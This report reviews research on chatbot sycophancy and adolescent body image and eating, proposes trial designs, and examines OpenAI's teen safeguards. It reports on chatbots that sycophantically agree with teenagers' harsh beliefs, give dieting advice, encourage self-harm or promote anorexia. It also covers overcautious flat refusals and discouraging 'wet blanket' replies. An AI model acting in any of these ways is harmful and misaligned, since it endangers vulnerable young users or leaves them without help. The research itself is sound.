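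In a 2023 study by Di Dio and colleagues, described by Nagata and colleagues, adolescents took more risks when an avatar encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them. The study involved the relevant age group and measured decisions rather than opinions. However, the avatars urged a course of action instead of agreeing with something the adolescents had confided, and the decisions did not involve food. The effect of discouragement is as relevant as that of encouragement, since it suggests that a character that discourages a harmful plan might do some good.

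### A four-week trial of chatbot use

Studies of single conversations can't measure the effects of daily chatbot use. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI reported a four-week trial with 981 adults. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

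Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. This result attracted the most attention, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. Those who were becoming lonelier may have started using it more.

People randomly assigned to have personal conversations with a chatbot became slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but also tended to become less dependent on it. These results don't support the simple view that confiding in a chatbot makes people rely on it.

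The trial provides no direct evidence about sycophancy, because every group used a version of the same chatbot and the researchers did not vary how much it agreed with users. They also didn't measure body dissatisfaction or eating, and adults with jobs and families may use a chatbot quite differently from a 14-year-old. The trial is useful here mainly because it shows that researchers can randomise aspects of chatbot use for weeks at a time.

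### Tessa, JEM and other scripted chatbots

The trials that did measure eating or body image tested scripted, or rule-based, chatbots rather than generative ones such as ChatGPT. Designers write a scripted chatbot's replies in advance, and the program chooses among them based on the button the user presses or the words she types. A generative chatbot composes a new reply each time. A scripted chatbot can praise a plan to skip lunch only if one of its prewritten replies happens to do so. But it may fail to recognize the plan, because its designers can't prepare for everything a user might write.

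Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. In a trial published in 2022, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues randomly assigned 700 women aged 18 to 30 at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list. Women who used Tessa were slightly less concerned about their weight and shape than those on the waiting list, by 0.20 standard deviations after three months and 0.19 after six. The two groups did not differ in how far they had internalised the thin ideal.

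The effect on these concerns was about the same size as the effect on symptoms in the trials of written disclosure, where nobody replied. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of trials measured different outcomes and most of the writing trials had a stricter comparison group. Still, it shows why a chatbot's benefit can't automatically be attributed to its replies. Tessa's users also learned about body image and spent time thinking about it, which may have helped them.

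The trial is evidence about the version of Tessa it tested, not about ChatGPT or every later version of Tessa. Tessa was withdrawn in 2023 because it gave dieting advice, but it gave that advice after the provider had added generative AI, so the incident doesn't overturn the trial's result. It does show that a trial's findings may no longer apply once a company changes how its chatbot produces replies.

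Accounts differ on how strictly scripted Tessa was before that. *Private Yet Social* describes it as based on a large language model. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* notes that researchers reported Tessa was rule-based, but that it also included a proprietary AI algorithm. As an example of Tessa's failures, the same paper cites a user who wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!"

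The paper treats such replies as evidence that Tessa was not truly rule-based. That evidence is weak, because a script could easily make the same mistake. If its designers expect users to list things they like about themselves, the program may praise whatever they type. The reply also wasn't sycophantic in the usual sense. Tessa responded as if the user had said something positive about herself, and did not agree that she was worthless. To someone who had just disclosed how unhappy she was, that could have felt like being ignored.

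*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, discusses the difficulty of building such a system, in this case a rule-based program for adult women at risk. Designers can check every scripted reply before anyone sees it, but for each improvement they must anticipate another way users might answer.

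JEM, the current version of a body-image chatbot called KIT, is also scripted. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* reports that young people seeking help responded well to KIT, as did parents and carers. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* uses a survey to evaluate JEM's first six months of public use. Such a survey can show whether respondents found the chatbot useful, but not how they would have felt without it. People who gave up after a minute are also unlikely to fill it in.

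At least one randomised trial has tested a body-image chatbot in teenagers. In 2023, Emily Matheson and colleagues reported that a chatbot called Topity slightly improved body image among Brazilian adolescents, compared with a group that only answered questionnaires. Topity led users through short exercises designed by specialists, so the trial supports such exercises but provides little evidence about open-ended conversations in which the teenager chooses the subject.

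### A generative chatbot used by people with eating disorders

*Private Yet Social* comes closer to that kind of conversation, because participants could write what they liked and a language model wrote the replies. The 26 participants had eating disorders and used the chatbot, WellnessBot, in their everyday lives. Many felt it helped them with recovery, and none questioned its inappropriate replies, despite the researchers' warning.

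Two researchers read the conversations every day so they could step in if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or endangered anyone's life, which it never did. When it responded badly to someone who was pleased about losing weight, they let the conversation continue to see how the user would react. They told participants about the errors in interviews afterwards.

Researchers also checked what participants asked WellnessBot to help them with, which no one does for a teenager using a general-purpose chatbot. Each participant gave it a personal recovery plan, including goals and warning signs, and two researchers reviewed these plans for anything that might reinforce the illness. They asked one person to remove a reference to restricting food from a goal that otherwise sounded healthy.

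This is good evidence that people with eating disorders can overlook bad advice from a chatbot they trust, but much weaker evidence about whether the advice affects them. Everyone used the same chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and ten days is a short time in an illness that often lasts for years. Participants reported no harm, but people who don't notice that a reply is harmful are unlikely to report its effects reliably. The participants were also adults who had volunteered to use a recovery tool.

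### Surveys of AI use and body satisfaction

Surveys have linked AI use to how young people feel about their bodies. Besides the study of 600 Pakistani students, Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Mexican youth. Those who used generative AI more were less satisfied with their bodies, while parental involvement appeared to be protective. The Mexican study's title refers to the "impact" of AI-generated images of the children themselves, but the study was cross-sectional, so it can't establish that the images caused the dissatisfaction. Neither study tested whether a chatbot agreed with anything the participants had confided.

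Another possibility is reverse causation, in which unhappiness leads to AI use rather than the other way round. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are unhappy with their bodies. Half of those 200 confide in a chatbot, as do 10% of the other 800, and the chatbots have no effect on anyone. Of the 180 teenagers who confide, 100 are unhappy with their bodies, or 56%. Of the 820 who don't confide, 100 are unhappy with their bodies, or 12%. A survey of these teenagers would still show a strong link between confiding in chatbots and body dissatisfaction.

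There is evidence that distress leads young people to AI. Nagata and colleagues describe a longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents, published in 2024, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI. The adolescents' wish to escape or find company accounted for part of this link. Dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later.

That study is a reason for caution about the surveys, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots are harmless. It measured dependence on AI in general, and its data predate many current products. A chatbot could also affect how someone eats without raising her scores for anxiety or depression. Causation could also run in both directions. A girl might start confiding in a chatbot because she hates her body, then hate her body more because of what the chatbot says.

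Similar problems affect surveys about loneliness. Common Sense Media found that 54% of young people who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. It acknowledges that one survey can't show whether AI makes children lonelier or lonely children use it more. In a study of young adults that Nagata and colleagues cite, those who used AI for emotional support had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had fewer symptoms of depression. This could be because emotional conversations are harmful, or because people with more symptoms need more support.

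Asking teenagers directly about harm avoids some of this confusion, because they describe what a chatbot did rather than how they feel in general. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 American adolescents. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that between 13% and 19% said chatbots had encouraged behaviour with real-world consequences, including risky activities, self-harm and unethical or illegal acts. Thirteen-year-olds reported several kinds of harm more often than older teenagers.

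These figures are high enough to be worrying, but they depend on what each teenager remembers and counts as encouragement. They also can't be used to estimate how many chatbots encouraged disordered eating. One girl might say a chatbot that supported her fasting had encouraged something risky. Another might think the same support was good health advice and report no harm, even though she could be in more danger.

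*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services for the state's lawmakers, lists sycophancy among the design features associated with emotional risks. It notes growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with harm, but finds little scientific evidence so far that these design features cause emotional harm across the population.

### What clinicians notice

Clinicians can notice a new pattern long before anyone has run a trial. For example, Emily Hemendinger has described people asking AI tools to rate their faces harshly, and the clinicians Winecoff and Klyman interviewed also raised concerns. Clinicians can also learn details that a survey would miss, such as what a patient typed, what she hoped to hear and what she did that evening.

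But clinicians mostly see people who are already ill, so they can't tell how many others had similar conversations without becoming ill. Patients also seem to use chatbots more than other people do. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 28% of the young people who had recently talked to a clinician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with an implied rate of about 17% among the rest. A therapist would therefore meet many patients who confide in chatbots even if the chatbots were harmless.

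Clinicians may underestimate the problem too, because many young people tell nobody about these conversations. A patient may be ashamed of asking a chatbot whether she looks fat, and of how often she asks. Even when she does talk about it, she may not be able to say whether the chatbot made her worse or she turned to it when she already felt bad.

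## How to design a study that tests the claim

Researchers can test whether a chatbot makes people worse, or whether people who are getting worse turn to it, by randomly assigning the kind of reply each person receives.

### Varying validation and agreement separately

Because chatbots often validate a feeling and endorse the belief behind it in the same reply, researchers need four versions, so that each part appears with and without the other. If someone writes "Everyone in my class is thinner than me. I look disgusting", the four might answer:

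| | Doesn't agree with the belief | Agrees with the belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Validates the feeling** | "That sounds really painful. Other people's sizes can't tell you what your body should look like." | "That sounds really painful. It does sound like you're bigger than the others." |
| **Doesn't validate the feeling** | "Other people's sizes can't tell you what your body should look like." | "It does sound like you're bigger than the others." |

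All four versions should discourage any plan to skip meals in the same way. Otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of endorsing a plan for the effect of endorsing a belief. The instructions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* list the chatbot's tone under one heading and its treatment of the user's claims under another, so researchers could adapt them by rewriting one list and leaving the other alone.

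Testing all four versions also shows whether agreement has a different effect when it comes with warmth. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. People trusted a neutral chatbot more if it shifted towards their opinion, but trusted a complimentary one less if it did. Compliments differ from emotional validation, and cars are a much less painful subject than bodies, but a study that tested only the complimentary chatbot would have found only that agreement reduced trust.

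*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing template. In this three-week experiment, 1,364 adults were randomly assigned to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Including both a neutral and a challenging chatbot was wise, because comparing agreement only with contradiction can't show whether agreement did harm or contradiction did good.

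All three chatbots had identical instructions on tone. But language models tend to affirm people even when not told to, so the researchers used a second step to remove "any residual validating or affirming language" from the neutral replies. That step may have removed sympathy as well as agreement, and a study of body image would need to keep the sympathy.

Researchers also need to check that they changed only what they meant to change. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement separately. In one experiment, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.17 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones on agreement, but also 1.85 higher on fawning and 0.46 higher on excitement. If the agreeing versions in a body-image study also seemed more excited, researchers couldn't tell whether agreement or excitement caused any effect they found.

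### A neutral chatbot, a human peer or a diary

The right way to find out whether agreement matters is to compare an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one. Comparing the agreeing chatbot with a human peer who also agrees would show whether it matters who is agreeing. Comparing it with writing that gets no reply would show whether the chatbot adds anything to the effect of putting feelings into words.

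A Canadian trial shows why it is useful to include a journal-writing group. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Without the journal group, someone might have concluded that the chatbot was harmful, but students who used it did no better or worse than those who kept a journal.

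The peers and the chatbot in that trial behaved differently, so it couldn't isolate the effect of having a human listener. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to doing so, because its human listeners and its chatbot received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. To test the peer analogy, researchers would also have to vary whether each listener agreed with the participant, then compare the effect of a human's agreement with that of the chatbot's. The human listeners would still be strangers following instructions, so they would lack a friend's standing with the participant.

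Written conversations are safer to use with teenagers. In *I am here for you*, 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas. The adolescents didn't confide anything themselves. Researchers could show teenagers the same reply labelled as either a friend's or a chatbot's. Like the experiment by Shomaker and Furman, this design would measure only the effect on an onlooker.

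### What is ethical with teenagers

Researchers should not make a chatbot agree more often with vulnerable teenagers' harsh remarks about their bodies. *Special Protections for Children as Research Subjects* sets out the US Department of Health and Human Services' rules for research on children that the department conducts or supports. Under these rules, when a study poses more than minimal risk and offers the children no direct benefit, an ethics board can approve it only if the extra risk is minor and the study is likely to produce vitally important knowledge about a disorder or condition the children have. Anything riskier needs a special federal review.

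Making the chatbot less agreeable is much easier to justify. Researchers could randomly assign teenagers who already use a chatbot to either the existing product or a version that still validates feelings but endorses fewer harsh beliefs, weight-loss goals and harmful plans. *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth*, by Thai, Davis and colleagues, used a similar design with 220 distressed students aged 17 to 25. The researchers asked half to limit social media to an hour a day and let the others use it as usual. After three weeks, those who cut down felt slightly better about their appearance and weight, while the others hardly changed.

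This design works only if the existing product agrees fairly often, so researchers should first run the paired test on both versions. If the replies barely differ, researchers couldn't conclude anything about agreement from finding no difference between the teenagers who used each version.

Before the trial, researchers should screen for eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and refer anyone at immediate risk to care. This protects the teenagers most likely to be harmed, but the results may not apply to them. During the trial, trained staff should review worrying conversations every day and contact the teenager or a parent when necessary. If staff help more teenagers in one group than in the other, they will shrink the difference the trial is meant to measure, so researchers should count these interventions as an outcome.

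An independent committee should also check the results at set points and stop the trial if one group's symptoms worsen by more than an amount fixed in advance. Researchers have to allow for the number of checks when they choose that amount, because more checks increase the chance of a false alarm.

Parents must usually give permission, and the teenagers must agree too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), one parent's permission can be enough for research that poses minimal risk or may benefit the child directly, but riskier research generally requires permission from both parents. Requiring permission could distort the sample, because teenagers who hide their chatbot conversations from their parents are unlikely to ask for permission to join a study about them. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told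 nobody.

### What to measure

| Outcome | Possible measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary body dissatisfaction | One question about how satisfied the teenager is with her appearance right now | Before and after a conversation |
| Eating symptoms | Questionnaires validated for adolescents on restriction, bingeing, purging and concern about weight and shape | At the start, then after 6 and 12 months |
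| Further reassurance seeking | How often she asks a chatbot or a person the same question again | Throughout |
| Disclosure to a human | Whether she has told a friend, a parent or a clinician | Every week |

Researchers have already used some of these measures with teenagers. In *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, a trial of the body-image chatbot Topity, Matheson, Smith and colleagues (2023) measured satisfaction in the moment with one question and lasting body esteem with a longer scale. *Outcomes of a Cluster Randomized Controlled Trial* describes a test of SoMe, a social media programme, that followed pupils in eight Australian schools for a year. *A Scoping Review of Eating Disorder Prevention and Body Image Programs* lists the SoMe trial's measures, which include standard questionnaires on restricting food and on concern about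 weight and shape.

The study should also measure whether teenagers tell another person about their eating, because a satisfying chat could replace a conversation with someone who can help. In a one-session experiment with 592 adults, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who used the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel they had talked about their problem enough. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations. A teenager who felt that way might seem better after the chat and still be worse off if she told nobody about her eating.

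### How many teenagers a study needs

By convention, researchers recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of finding one when none exists (5% significance). Two groups of equal size each need about 15.7/d² people, where d is the difference between their means in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power.

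Onset is a yes-or-no outcome, so it needs a different formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who develop disordered eating, the number of teenagers needed in each group is about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)². As an invented example, suppose 5% would develop it with the less agreeable version and 6.5% with the existing product, a difference of 15 cases per 1,000 teenagers.

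| Difference to detect | Needed per group at the end | To recruit per group if 84% stay | To recruit per group if 27% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 392 | 465 | 1,460 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 1,860 | 5,870 |
| Onset of 5% against 6.5% | 3,777 | 4,480 | 14,100 |

The last two columns use real dropout rates. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, about 84% of the adults assigned to a chatbot completed every session. In the Topity trial, only 27% of the adolescents answered the survey a month later, though the protocol, *Improving body image at scale among Brazilian adolescents*, had allowed for losing 25% of them. *Addressing the Negative Impact of Social Media on Body Image* (Ladwig, Schönhals and colleagues, 2025) reports that 84 of 157 women with raised eating disorder symptoms (54%) completed a German trial.

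Recruiting more people makes up for the number who drop out, but the results can still be biased if some kinds of participants are more likely to leave. Adolescents who dropped out of the Topity trial had felt worse about their weight at the start than those who stayed. If the same happened in a trial of chatbot agreement, it could lose the teenagers whose eating was getting worse.

Measuring everyone at the start reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can then account for existing differences. If scores at the start and end correlate at 0.6, the number falls from 392 per group to about 250. Testing combinations of replies requires more people. To detect that agreement does 0.2 standard deviations more harm with validation than without it, researchers would need about 785 people for each of the four versions, or 3,140 in all.

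### Why short experiments can't replace onset studies

Researchers can run a mood experiment without a company's help by building their own chatbot, recruiting several hundred adults online and measuring body dissatisfaction a few minutes after the chat. A study of the onset of disordered eating needs to follow thousands of teenagers for a year or more, and most of them may never tell a chatbot anything about their bodies.

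Suppose the existing product raises onset from 5% to 6.5%, but only among the 20% of users who make body-image disclosures. If everyone else's rate stays at 5%, the rate across all users rises only to 5.3%, and the trial would need about 85,000 teenagers per group. Recruiting only teenagers who had already made such disclosures would require far fewer participants, but only the company can find them, and it would need their permission to use their private messages for this. The company also controls which version each user gets and can tell whether it changes during the trial. Because the company has an interest in finding no harm, outside researchers should publish their analysis plan and the outcomes they will measure in advance, and be free to publish the results.

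A mood experiment can't replace an onset study because short-term and lasting effects can differ in either direction. In the Canadian trial, students were in a less negative mood after using the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but they were no less lonely at the end. In the Topity trial, the chatbot made no difference to how adolescents felt about their weight just after the three-day programme (0.01 standard deviations), but a small benefit appeared a month later (0.16). A girl might also feel worse for an hour after a chat without eating any differently.

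### When researchers can't randomise

Donated chat logs show what a chatbot said, but teenagers decide which parts to share. *YouthSafe* (2025) collected 344 conversations from teenagers who chose the parts they felt comfortable sharing, so a girl could leave out a conversation in which she asked whether she was fat. As her illness worsens, she may also express harsher beliefs and more dangerous plans, which gives the chatbot more to agree with. The logs would then show agreement increasing as she became more ill, even if the agreement had no effect on her.

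Researchers also can't tell from logs how a reply felt. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave language models private Instagram messages from 80 adolescents and had the models predict the adolescents' questionnaire answers. The models often inferred from supportive messages that an adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent had reported otherwise.

Researchers can ask teenagers about their feelings directly in repeated daily surveys, but the order of events can mislead them about cause. A girl who feels awful after lunch may open a chatbot at four and report feeling worse at bedtime. Her disordered eating may have caused both the chat and the worse mood. Asking how she feels just before each chat would help, though her mood might already have been falling and might have kept falling without the chat.

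Within-person analysis compares each teenager with herself, for instance in weeks of heavier and lighter chatbot use. A worsening illness can still explain a difference in her symptoms between those weeks, but her family history can't, because it stays the same.

Long gaps between surveys make the order of events even harder to establish. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start predicted lower well-being at the end only indirectly, through heavier use at the end. Because they measured that later use at the same time as well-being, people whose year had gone badly may have turned to the chatbot more. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults, chatbot use predicted later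 loneliness on one measure, and feeling disconnected predicted later chatbot use on another.

A sudden change to a chatbot can help test the claim, because an individual teenager's illness doesn't cause the change. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), Character.AI stopped allowing open-ended chats for under-18s on 25 November 2025. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after that date. But some teenagers give a false age, and the ban removed companionship and practical help along with any harmful agreement.

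### What each result would mean

Evidence would support the comparison with peers if agreement from a chatbot and from a peer harmed people by similar amounts and through the same process, such as making them criticise their bodies more. Most of that evidence would have to come from healthy adults or from teenagers reading conversations. A trial with teenagers would then have to show that a chatbot that agreed less also led to fewer symptoms of disordered eating.

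Other results would suggest that the chatbot causes harm in a different way. Teenagers might do worse with the existing product only if they used it late at night or asked for reassurance twenty times a day, which few friends would tolerate. They might also do worse with both versions than when writing with no reply, and then agreement would not be the main problem.

A trial would be evidence against harm only if the existing product clearly agreed more often than the less agreeable version, most participants stayed in the study, and the results ruled out any difference large enough to matter. A nonsignificant result is not enough. With 392 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so even an estimated effect of zero would not rule out a small harm, which could affect many teenagers in a product with millions of users. With 3,777 per group and a 5% onset rate,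 the margin is about one percentage point. If teenagers using the less agreeable version developed more symptoms or stopped confiding in anyone, that would be evidence that reducing agreement in this way is itself harmful.

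## What a supportive reply should do, and what safeguards now require

Nobody has run such a trial with teenagers, but chatbots have to answer them now, so developers must choose replies on weaker evidence. Take the teenager who writes, "Everyone in my class is thinner than me. I look disgusting. I'm going to start skipping lunch." A good reply might be:

> Sitting in class all day with those thoughts must be exhausting. Feeling disgusting doesn't mean you are, and comparing yourself with everyone around you can make the feeling stronger. I don't think you should skip lunch, because being hungry can make these thoughts harder to escape. What was happening today when you decided to skip it? If you'd like to tell a parent, a school nurse or a doctor, I can help you work out what to say.

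### The reply line by line

Clinical practice supports every line of this reply, but there is much less evidence from tests:

| What the line does | Support from clinical practice | Support from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the feeling | Therapists use emotional validation deliberately | People doing stressful arithmetic felt worse after invalidating responses than after validating ones |
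| Leaves the belief unendorsed | Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to question distorted thoughts | Comparison is linked to symptoms, but that doesn't show that pointing this out helps |
| Declines the plan | Regular eating is a basic part of treatment for eating disorders | Adolescents took fewer risks when an avatar discouraged them, though not with food |
| Asks an open question | Clinicians often ask about the feeling behind a question | No direct test |
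| Makes it easier to tell someone | Families and doctors can notice symptoms and arrange treatment | One woman with anorexia told her husband after a chatbot suggested it |

The first line describes the teenager's day and makes no claim about the chatbot's feelings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, criticises phrases such as "that sounds upsetting" and "I'm glad you told me" because they imply that the chatbot has an inner life. That is a reasonable concern with a lonely 13-year-old, but a developer who cut every such phrase could easily cut the sympathy too.

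The second line mildly contradicts her. Ignoring the word "disgusting" would be risky because she might take silence as agreement, but "you look amazing" would be hollow reassurance.

The third line doesn't suggest a healthier way to lose weight, because that would accept that she needs to lose some.

The open question in the model reply is based on how clinicians work. Savannah Erwin, one of the experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said that clinicians try not to reason with an eating disorder, because the illness doesn't follow logic. If a patient asks why she needs to eat a certain amount, Erwin might tell her that she seems unsure how to nourish herself, and ask what nourishment means to her. The model reply's question is about the teenager's day rather than her body. Brittany Matheson, another of the experts, had to warn developers that even a relaxation exercise could do harm if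 it directed attention to the stomach or thighs.

If the teenager answers that she has already stopped eating or feels faint, the chatbot should tell her plainly that she needs medical help now and that she should tell an adult straight away.

The last line offers help with a conversation she will have outside the chat. It also doesn't promise secrecy, because a chatbot shouldn't make that promise if its company may alert her parents.

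### Three replies that fail

Praising the plan is the most obvious form of agreement, but a chatbot can refuse to endorse it and still return to the subject of diet. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT sometimes ended replies to teenagers in crisis with offers such as "I can help you figure out what healthy eating looks like". For someone with disordered eating, such an offer could lead to another long conversation about food.

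Reassurance fails when it is repeated. Telling a teenager "You don't look disgusting, I promise" is kind on Monday, but by Thursday she may be asking every night and believing the answer less each time. A better reply on Thursday would be, "You've asked me this every night this week, and my answer doesn't seem to help for long. What are the evenings like for you?" This offers her the kind of support that Halldorsson and Salkovskis distinguished from reassurance. The chatbot can only reply this way if it remembers earlier conversations. Otherwise, it will give the same reassurance every night.

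A chatbot might flatly refuse by saying, "I can't discuss this. Please contact a mental health professional." This reply endorses nothing, so it would do well in many audits. In the study by Pucci and colleagues, the clinician judged every refusal safe. But a teenager who has just confided in someone for the first time might conclude that the subject is too shameful to discuss. She may also have no professional to contact.

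### Whether a general-purpose chatbot should answer at all

Some clinicians would rather keep people with eating disorders away from chatbots than improve the replies. In *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author argue that companies design chatbots to keep people engaged, which makes the chatbots agreeable, and that validation can accelerate an eating disorder even if it helps with other problems. They advise patients to avoid AI therapists and companions until safe, specialised chatbots exist. Common Sense Media went further after testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in 2025. Its senior director of AI programs, Robbie Torney, said it is "not safe for kids to use AI for mental health support".

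The advice from Frances and his co-author is sensible for someone with a diagnosis, particularly if a clinician can offer her something better. It is less useful for a girl who is about to skip her first lunch. She doesn't think she has an eating disorder and may not see her message as seeking mental health support. Their commentary also relies on tests of AI tools from 2023 and on Character.AI characters that promoted anorexia, which are weak evidence of how a current general-purpose chatbot would answer her.

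Other researchers want experts to build systems for this purpose. In *From Skepticism to Support*, Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025) argue that general-purpose AI often produces harmful content when prompted about eating disorders, while specialised AI can support people at risk. They see specialised AI as an addition to human care, for the many people who can't get treatment. Frances and his co-author also want specialised systems, so the two groups mainly disagree about how close a safe one is.

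The best evidence for the optimists is a 2025 trial of Therabot by Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues. Unlike Tessa and Topity, Therabot was generative, and its developers had trained it on conversations written with expert input. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, the at-risk participants who used Therabot were less concerned about their weight than those on a waiting list. Because the trial compared Therabot only with a waiting list, it can't show which part of the experience helped. Staff also monitored the conversations, which a company with a billion users would struggle to do in the same way.

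A specialised chatbot also has to reach the teenager, who will probably type her message into whatever is already open on her phone. Experts might therefore do more good by improving how general-purpose chatbots first reply and having them then direct her to a specialised service.

Practitioners who work with children tend to assume that these conversations will happen anyway. Gilmour and Toseeb, in *We can't stop teens asking AI about body image*, suggest that young people like chatbots partly because of their "low expressed emotion". A chatbot doesn't show shock or rush to make a referral. That calm may be what allows a teenager who dreads an adult's reaction to ask at all, and an alarmed refusal would take it away.

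Gilmour and Toseeb advise adults to assume that a young person uses chatbots and to ask what sorts of questions she might ask them. If she is willing, she and the adult can read an exchange together and talk about which parts to trust. This could bring an adult into conversations that most young people keep private, which a chatbot's reply cannot do alone.

The claim that refusal drives teenagers away is plausible but untested. The closest evidence comes from research cited by Winecoff and Klyman, in which social media users who lost recovery posts to strict moderation described feeling erased. But losing a community is different from having a chatbot decline to answer. Nobody seems to have tracked whether teenagers who meet a refusal then tell a parent, try another chatbot or go to a pro-eating-disorder forum. The case for refusing depends heavily on which they do.

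A chatbot can refuse to help a teenager with her plan and still keep talking with her about why she made it. Richard Lopez's suggestion that a tool should stop when a young person is venting very negatively makes more sense late in a long, repetitive conversation than in response to a first disclosure.

### Chatbots that gently challenge

Winecoff and Klyman describe "antagonistic" AI, which gently challenges users' beliefs instead of mirroring them, as a promising alternative to sycophancy. Designers could borrow techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as helping someone reframe a distorted thought or do the opposite of what a feeling urges. Scripted chatbots have already used such techniques. Frances and his co-author also want "reality testing" to replace sycophancy.

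A challenge can sound like a dismissal. If a girl says she is disgusting and the chatbot replies, "What evidence do you have for that?", she may feel interrogated. She may also have plenty of evidence ready, as many of the friends did in the conversations Becker and colleagues collected.

A therapist can notice when a patient goes quiet and adjust, but a chatbot can detect only that a teenager has stopped typing. After acknowledging her feeling, it should therefore start with a smaller challenge than a therapist might use. For example, it could say "Feeling disgusting doesn't mean you are," which questions the step from a feeling to a fact without asking her to defend herself.

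Developers also need to watch for overcorrection, such as the "wet blanket" replies that became slightly more common with Claude Sonnet 5. A discouraging reply matters more here than it would to someone who wanted praise for a business plan, because a teenager who has found the courage to confide in a chatbot might not try again.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

One test of a safeguard is whether it would stop a chatbot from telling the teenager, "It does sound like you're bigger than the others." A rule against explicit harmful content could miss that sentence because it contains no diet, instructions or praise for being thin.

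OpenAI's usage policies would probably allow a chatbot to agree with a teenager's sad remark about their body. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the policies prohibit promoting eating disorders, but agreeing with a sad remark isn't promotion in any ordinary sense. The policies also mainly govern what people may do with ChatGPT.

The company's instructions to its models come closer. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles for users aged 13 to 17 that the company added to the Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave. The models should take extra care with body image, disordered eating, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. They should also encourage teenagers to seek support offline, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.

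Naming body image separately means that "extra care" also applies to conversations where nobody has mentioned a diet or an illness. But "extra care" could mean questioning a harsh belief, sympathising with it or changing the subject, and the summary doesn't specify which. OpenAI also describes the principles as intended behaviour, so only tests can show how its models actually respond to teenagers.

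In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Two of them, faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, conflict when a girl asks for encouragement to skip lunch, at least if her intent means only what she has asked for.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. This version has default protections for eating disorders and can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the safeguards also cover extreme beauty standards and unhealthy dieting, though OpenAI doesn't guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

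These protections mostly concern kinds of content. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, but a chatbot could follow both rules and still agree that a girl is too big. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, teenagers can also turn up ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. In the experiments described earlier, models trained to be warmer agreed with more false beliefs. A tone setting may not have the same effect, but the paired test would be an easy way to check.

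*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports the experts' view that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Psychiatrists decided in advance which mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service.

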